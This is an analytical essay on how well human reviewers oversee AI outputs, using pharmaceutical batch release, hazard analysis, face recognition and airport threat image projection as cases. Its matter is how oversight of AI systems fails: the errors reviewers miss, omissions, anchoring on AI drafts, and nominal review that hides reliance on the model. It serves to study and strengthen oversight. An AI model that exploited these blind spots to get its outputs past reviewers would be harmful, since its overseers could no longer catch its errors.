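A program can check some outputs with a fixed test, such as whether each temperature the assistant quotes matches the production data. For other outputs, experts can decide the right answers for a sample of cases. They might rate the severity of 500 past deviations (departures from a procedure or limit) and count how often the assistant agrees. This gives the factory an error rate, but it doesn't tell the officer whether today's rating is right. If the assistant explains why a tank overheated, the officer can check the explanation only by investigating the tank again. If it predicts that the batch will stay stable until its expiry date, nobody can check that before signing.

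| How to check | Outputs of the batch-record assistant | What the officer can learn before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed test | Quoted readings, working links, batch number | Whether this output passes the test |
| Compare a sample with known answers | Severity ratings, transcriptions of handwritten notes | How often such outputs are wrong |
| Redo the work | Cause of a deviation, completeness of the summary | Whether this output is right, but without saving time |
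| Wait for the outcome | Effect of a temperature excursion on shelf life | Whether the prediction is plausible |

The recommendation to release can depend on all of these outputs, so passing the fixed tests doesn't establish that it is right.

How easily an officer can check a recommendation also depends on what the assistant recommends. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check given the right supporting information. A recommendation to reject a batch can be like this. If the assistant links to a failed test, the officer can confirm the failure in a minute, and one failure may be enough to justify rejection. A recommendation to release implies that nothing in the record is seriously wrong, which no single link can show. Officers will therefore probably catch more wrong rejections than wrong releases,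 although wrong releases are the ones that could hurt patients.

Passing quick checks can also make a reviewer too confident. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a quick local check, a full recomputation and a judgement of plausibility as different kinds of evidence. In one of its biology tasks, a proposed stretch of gene could pass several quick tests and fail only on a longer scan. An officer who opens ten links and finds every entry in order has done something similar to running those quick tests.

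Known answers are harder to get when experts must use judgement. *One note in three* (2026) examined errors in notes by three AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. A strict verification panel confirmed 32% of suspected wrong doses and measurements, but only about 5% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading. A lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5% of a sample of those suspected misplacements. A factory that counts only errors it can prove may therefore report a low *e* (the share of outputs that are wrong) for a task merely because its errors are hard to prove.

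### What is missing from the page

Omissions need separate treatment because the officer has nothing to click on. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through seven language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the nine systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

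A second AI reader would therefore help with many errors but might miss the same omissions as the first. It could also create a lot of work. The system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were justified.

A factory can make it possible to check for some omissions by getting a list of what should be there from another source. The guard described earlier could use the production data to do this for temperature excursions, but not for handwritten notes, because no list would include them.

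Some errors also become visible only across many cases. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes an AI tool that rated deviations for a European drug company. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool gave low or medium ratings. Reviewers who saw one rating at a time could have noticed the error only by assessing each deviation from scratch. The company now requires an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

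### The competence shadow

Even an officer who reads the full record may miss something if they read the summary first, because it has suggested what to look for. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow: AI-generated analysis narrows what a reviewer considers. The theory concerns engineers who identify hazards in a new product, such as a robot that helps elderly people at home. It has four mechanisms:

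- Scope framing: if the AI's list covers collisions and mechanical faults, the engineer may not think about how a resident with dementia would react to the robot.
- Attention allocation: checking the listed hazards is a finite job with visible progress, so it takes up most of the time the engineer could spend looking for missing ones.
- Confidence asymmetry: an engineer who finds a hazard that the AI didn't list may doubt it and drop it.
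- Time compression: managers who see the AI produce a draft in minutes shorten the schedule.

Siddique multiplies these effects. Let *q*ₕ be the share of hazards an engineer finds alone, *q*ₐ the share the AI finds, and *s* the share of the engineer's usual ability that remains after all four effects. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, together they find

*q*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ) × *s* × *q*ₕ.

Suppose a robot has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 85, and the AI finds 65. If the AI had no effect on the engineer, the engineer would find about 30 of the 35 that the AI missed, for a total of 95. Siddique assumes that the four mechanisms leave 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of the engineer's ability, which multiply to about 10%. The engineer then finds only three of the 35, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would find alone.

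Siddique derives a formula for each of four ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | *q*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ) × *s* × *q*ₕ | 68% |
| AI and *k* engineers work separately, then one engineer merges the results | 1 − *b* − (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *q*ₕ)ᵏ × (1 − *q*ₐ) | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and cross-references | *q*ₕ × (1 − *m*) | 84% |
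| Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | *q*ₕ + (1 − *q*ₕ) × *a* × *f* × *q*ₐ | 90% |

Here *b* is the share of hazards that everyone overlooks because of shared blind spots (12%), *ρ* is the correlation behind those blind spots (0.3), and *m* is the loss from giving the AI work that needed an engineer's judgement (1.5%). In the last row, *a* is the share of the AI's suggestions that the engineer accepts (70%), and *f* is how freely the AI searches after seeing the engineer's draft (70%).

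All of these values are illustrative, and Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the shadow effects in safety engineering. The examples also aren't fully comparable, because the 88% comes from three engineers and the 68% from one. Three reviewers of the AI's draft would reach 73% on the same assumptions. With one engineer, the formula for separate work gives 84%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. This can't be right, because adding the AI's list doesn't remove hazards the engineer has already found. The 90% is based on the engineer having full time for the first draft, and it would fall to 81% if a tighter schedule cut *q*ₕ by 15%.

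The ranking is more credible than the percentages. With the same *q*ₕ and *q*ₐ, reviewing the AI's draft finds more hazards than working alone only if the engineer keeps at least 67% of their usual ability to find what the AI missed. A better model would also change the result. By Siddique's formula, reviewing the draft is no worse than working alone once the AI finds about 84% of hazards by itself (the paper gives 74%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip). If the AI found 95%, the engineer's review would add less than half a percentage point. The process would then work well, but the evidence for that would have to come from testing the model.

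### Does human review conceal reliance?

The case against validation boundaries that depend on human review has four premises:

1. Makers and regulators accept less evidence about a model because a person reviews its output.
2. This is justified only if the person would catch enough of the model's errors.
3. For many outputs, the person cannot check without redoing the work, and so relies on the model.
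4. The records show that a person made the decision, but not how far that person relied on the model.

If all four are true, a model can in effect make decisions while staying outside the boundary, and an inspector may not be able to tell.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes a similar argument about public agencies. Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a nominal reviewer. Fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that research doesn't support the assumption that people can provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and shift blame from the leaders who choose a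 system to the staff who operate it.

Green illustrates shifted blame with a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Premise 1 is too broad if it implies that regulators ask for nothing in return for less testing. Under the PIC/S draft on AI in drug factories, a manufacturer that tests a model less has to monitor the model's human operator. But FDA's exclusion for clinical decision support doesn't require anyone to measure whether doctors review the advice, so the premise holds for some of the boundaries in use today.

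A reviewer who misses many errors can still be useful, and a doctor may do better with an imperfect tool than without one. These points may be raised against premise 2, but they make a different argument for the tool. If the results are good because the model is rarely wrong, the maker needs evidence about the model. Credit for human review still depends on *d*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

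Green finds the same confusion in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court defended the score's use partly on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, so somebody has to show that it changes them for the better.

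Outputs that are hard to produce but easy to check are a clear exception to Premise 3. Finding a mathematical proof can take years, but if its author writes it in a formal language, a small program can check every step. The NASA proposal for model checkers described earlier relies on the same idea. So does a method Tan mentions for software that reports that a set of logical constraints has no solution.

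Such a checker can make even an unreliable model useful. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 86% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts, according to a formula in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, and the checker can then identify a correct answer. Without a checker, a majority vote among the ten could select a plausible wrong answer.

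*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI agents, claims that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Proofs are an exception, but a proof checker confirms only the statement that someone wrote down. For instance, a proof that a car meets the earlier 60-metre braking requirement wouldn't show that it is safe on ice. Most of what a quality officer needs to know about a batch has no formal statement to prove.

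Premise 4 describes how organisations keep records, which they could change. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even if engineers worked one out themselves and accepted the other from an AI. A factory could record what the officer concluded before seeing the recommendation, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes for reviews of AI-written software. The paper also suggests comparing reviewers' override rate with the model's measured error rate, and holds that someone who never overrides a model known to make errors is not reviewing. That rule is too strict for short periods, because if a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who has seen 500 has a 61% chance of having had nothing to correct.

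The argument is therefore sound where nobody has measured *d* and the outputs have no easy, complete check, but it doesn't show that human review can never work. Green calls the best achievable performance an open empirical question, and cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green proposes requiring evidence before adoption, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by public review and continued monitoring. Batch release may be easier to test than sentencing, because experts can more often agree on the right answer.

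### Measuring detection with planted errors

A factory can measure *d* by giving officers deliberately wrong recommendations. It might take the record of a batch it has already dealt with, remove a failed test from the assistant's summary, and put the case in an officer's normal queue. The original record stays intact, and the system blocks any resulting release.

Suppose an officer catches all 59 planted errors. If the officer's true detection rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The result therefore supports a *d* above 95% with 95% confidence. Higher rates and occasional misses require more trials:

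| Planted errors missed | Trials to support *d* above 95% | Trials to support *d* above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, so the perfect score supports a detection rate above about 89%. The test included no omissions, so it didn't measure how well the reviewer catches them.

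An officer who handles five batches a day sees about 1,100 a year. If one case in 50 contained a planted error, the officer would need almost three years to see 59 planted errors and more than 13 years to see 299. Ten officers together could see 59 in about three months, but the result would describe the team's average. Each officer would have seen only about six, and an officer who catches 80% of planted errors has a 26% chance of catching all six.

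#### Errors that nobody planted

The result applies only to errors like those in the test. Suppose the kinds of error planted in the test make up 80% of the assistant's real errors, and officers catch 99% of those but only 20% of the rest. The true *d* is then about 83%. More trials with the same kinds of error would make the 99% estimate more precise but would not reveal the lower catch rate for the rest.

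It is also easy to plant errors that are too obvious. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and making a harder set took several attempts. Even then, Litvak did not know how closely the errors resembled those in real papers. A factory could instead plant mistakes that its assistant has made, but only those that somebody noticed.

Planting errors may also make officers more alert. If the assistant is wrong in 1% of cases and the factory plants errors in another 2%, officers see three times as many errors as before. This alertness is a benefit, but the measured *d* then applies only while the planting continues. The factory should also count how often officers reject correct advice, because an officer who rejected all advice would catch every planted error.

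#### Airport screening

Airports have used this method for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the security officer spots it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that officers get a message when they catch or miss a planted image, or report a threat where the system had not planted one. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 work by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that mentions radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

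TIP is part of Britain's regulated aviation security programme for cabin baggage. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by the supplier QinetiQ, says the company has supported this work for over 20 years. It also describes TIP as a way to keep officers motivated and familiar with threats, so the planted images serve as training as well as measurement.

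Airports have had trouble making the test realistic. Monichetti and Snyder (2000) set out a US government study in *Test and Evaluation Plan* to compare officers' performance on planted and real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images still look artificial, which could undermine the test. If a planted knife has an odd outline, an officer can learn to recognise the outline instead of the knife.

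Measuring detection doesn't show what working conditions should be, either. EU rules limit officers to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, there is little evidence about how performance changes over that time.

Screening is also easier to test than batch release in one respect, because the threat is somewhere in the image in front of the officer. In batch release, the assistant's summary may omit a failed test without any sign that it is missing. To test for this, a factory would have to leave failed tests out of summaries on purpose and keep them in the underlying record, where a careful officer could find them.

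### Qualifying the person and the system together

Drapeau proposes that drug makers qualify each person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task. An officer might be qualified to use version 3 of the assistant to find similar past deviations, but not to determine what caused a new one. Drapeau advises companies on AI and workforce qualification and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but Siddique independently calls for safety engineers to qualify whole workflows instead of tools.

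A joint test of the officer and the assistant could be modeled on the simulated fill that makers of sterile drugs use to test their filling lines. Staff run the line with a liquid that microbes can grow in instead of the drug, and perform all the interventions that normal production requires. If microbes grow in the filled containers, the run fails, whether the cause was the room, the equipment or someone's technique, so strength in one can't make up for failure in another. A joint test could similarly reveal that a good model and a competent officer work badly together.

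The analogy is imperfect because the liquid can reveal contamination that nobody anticipated, whereas a planted error shows only whether the officer catches a kind of mistake the test's designers thought of. Drapeau accepts that reviewers must catch failures they cannot necessarily see, and suggests testing whether they notice specific ones, such as the model exceeding its intended use.

#### What a model update does

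Under Drapeau's scheme, a change to any part of the combination requires a reassessment, so a single update can make every officer's qualification out of date. The PIC/S draft would require the manufacturer to decide whether to retest the model after any change to it, and to justify a decision not to. The draft has no matching rule for retesting the people who review the model's output.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study of face recognition, suggests that such a rule is needed. In the study, 801 untrained volunteers judged pairs of photographs. Most pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms would wrongly match at a given security setting. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict. They missed 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest, where the algorithms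 make far fewer such errors. This supports the earlier argument that the errors left in a better system are harder to spot. A company that moved from the loosest setting to the strictest but kept the old *d* would underestimate the false matches that get past reviewers by a factor of about 2.5.

At the strictest setting, reviewers' miss rates also differed almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches per setting, so a few difficult faces could account for much of the difference. But the result shows that an update could lower *d* without changing the model's overall accuracy. The volunteers failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches, although these were difficult pairs. Such reviewers could easily do more harm than good if a company let them overrule an accurate system.

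Reusing the old planted errors after an update would not reveal this problem, because those errors stay the same while the model's real mistakes change. The factory would first have to have experts fully review a sample of the new version's output to find its errors, and then plant those. It can do this only if it knows about the update.

### What each remedy costs

Joint qualification takes a lot of staff time because each officer must be tested on each task. With six officers, three tasks and 59 planted errors for each combination, a factory needs 1,062 faulty cases. If one test case in five is faulty and each case takes ten minutes, the officers spend 885 hours on the test. If the model changes every quarter, repeating the test each time takes the equivalent of about two full-time jobs. Testing only a sample of officers would take less time, but it would not show that each officer is competent.

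| Remedy | Main cost | Reliance it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test or proof checker | Writing and validating the rule | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
| Officer reaches a decision before seeing the advice | Full review time for every batch | Errors that the officer and the assistant both miss |
| Comparison of results across sites and months | An analyst's time, and a delay while data accumulate | Errors spread evenly across sites and months |
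| Planted errors | Realistic cases and a safe way to intercept them | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Joint qualification | New tests for each person, task and version | The same kinds, and unannounced changes to the model |
| Full second review of a random sample | About three hours per batch | Rare errors, and errors that both reviewers miss |

The second review in the last row is the most direct way to look for errors that nobody anticipated. It measures how often the final decision is wrong, without needing separate values for *e* and *d*. Suppose a second officer who hasn't seen the assistant's output reads 299 randomly chosen records, which takes about 900 hours, and finds no wrong decisions. If that officer would have caught every wrong decision, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 records and 9,000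 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work.

A reviewer cannot use any of these remedies to check a prediction before its outcome is known. If the assistant predicts that a brief temperature excursion won't shorten a medicine's shelf life, a second officer can only judge whether that is plausible. The factory can keep samples of the batch, test them over the following months and compare the results with the prediction. By then, patients may have taken the medicine, so the factory would need separate stability data to justify releasing the batch.
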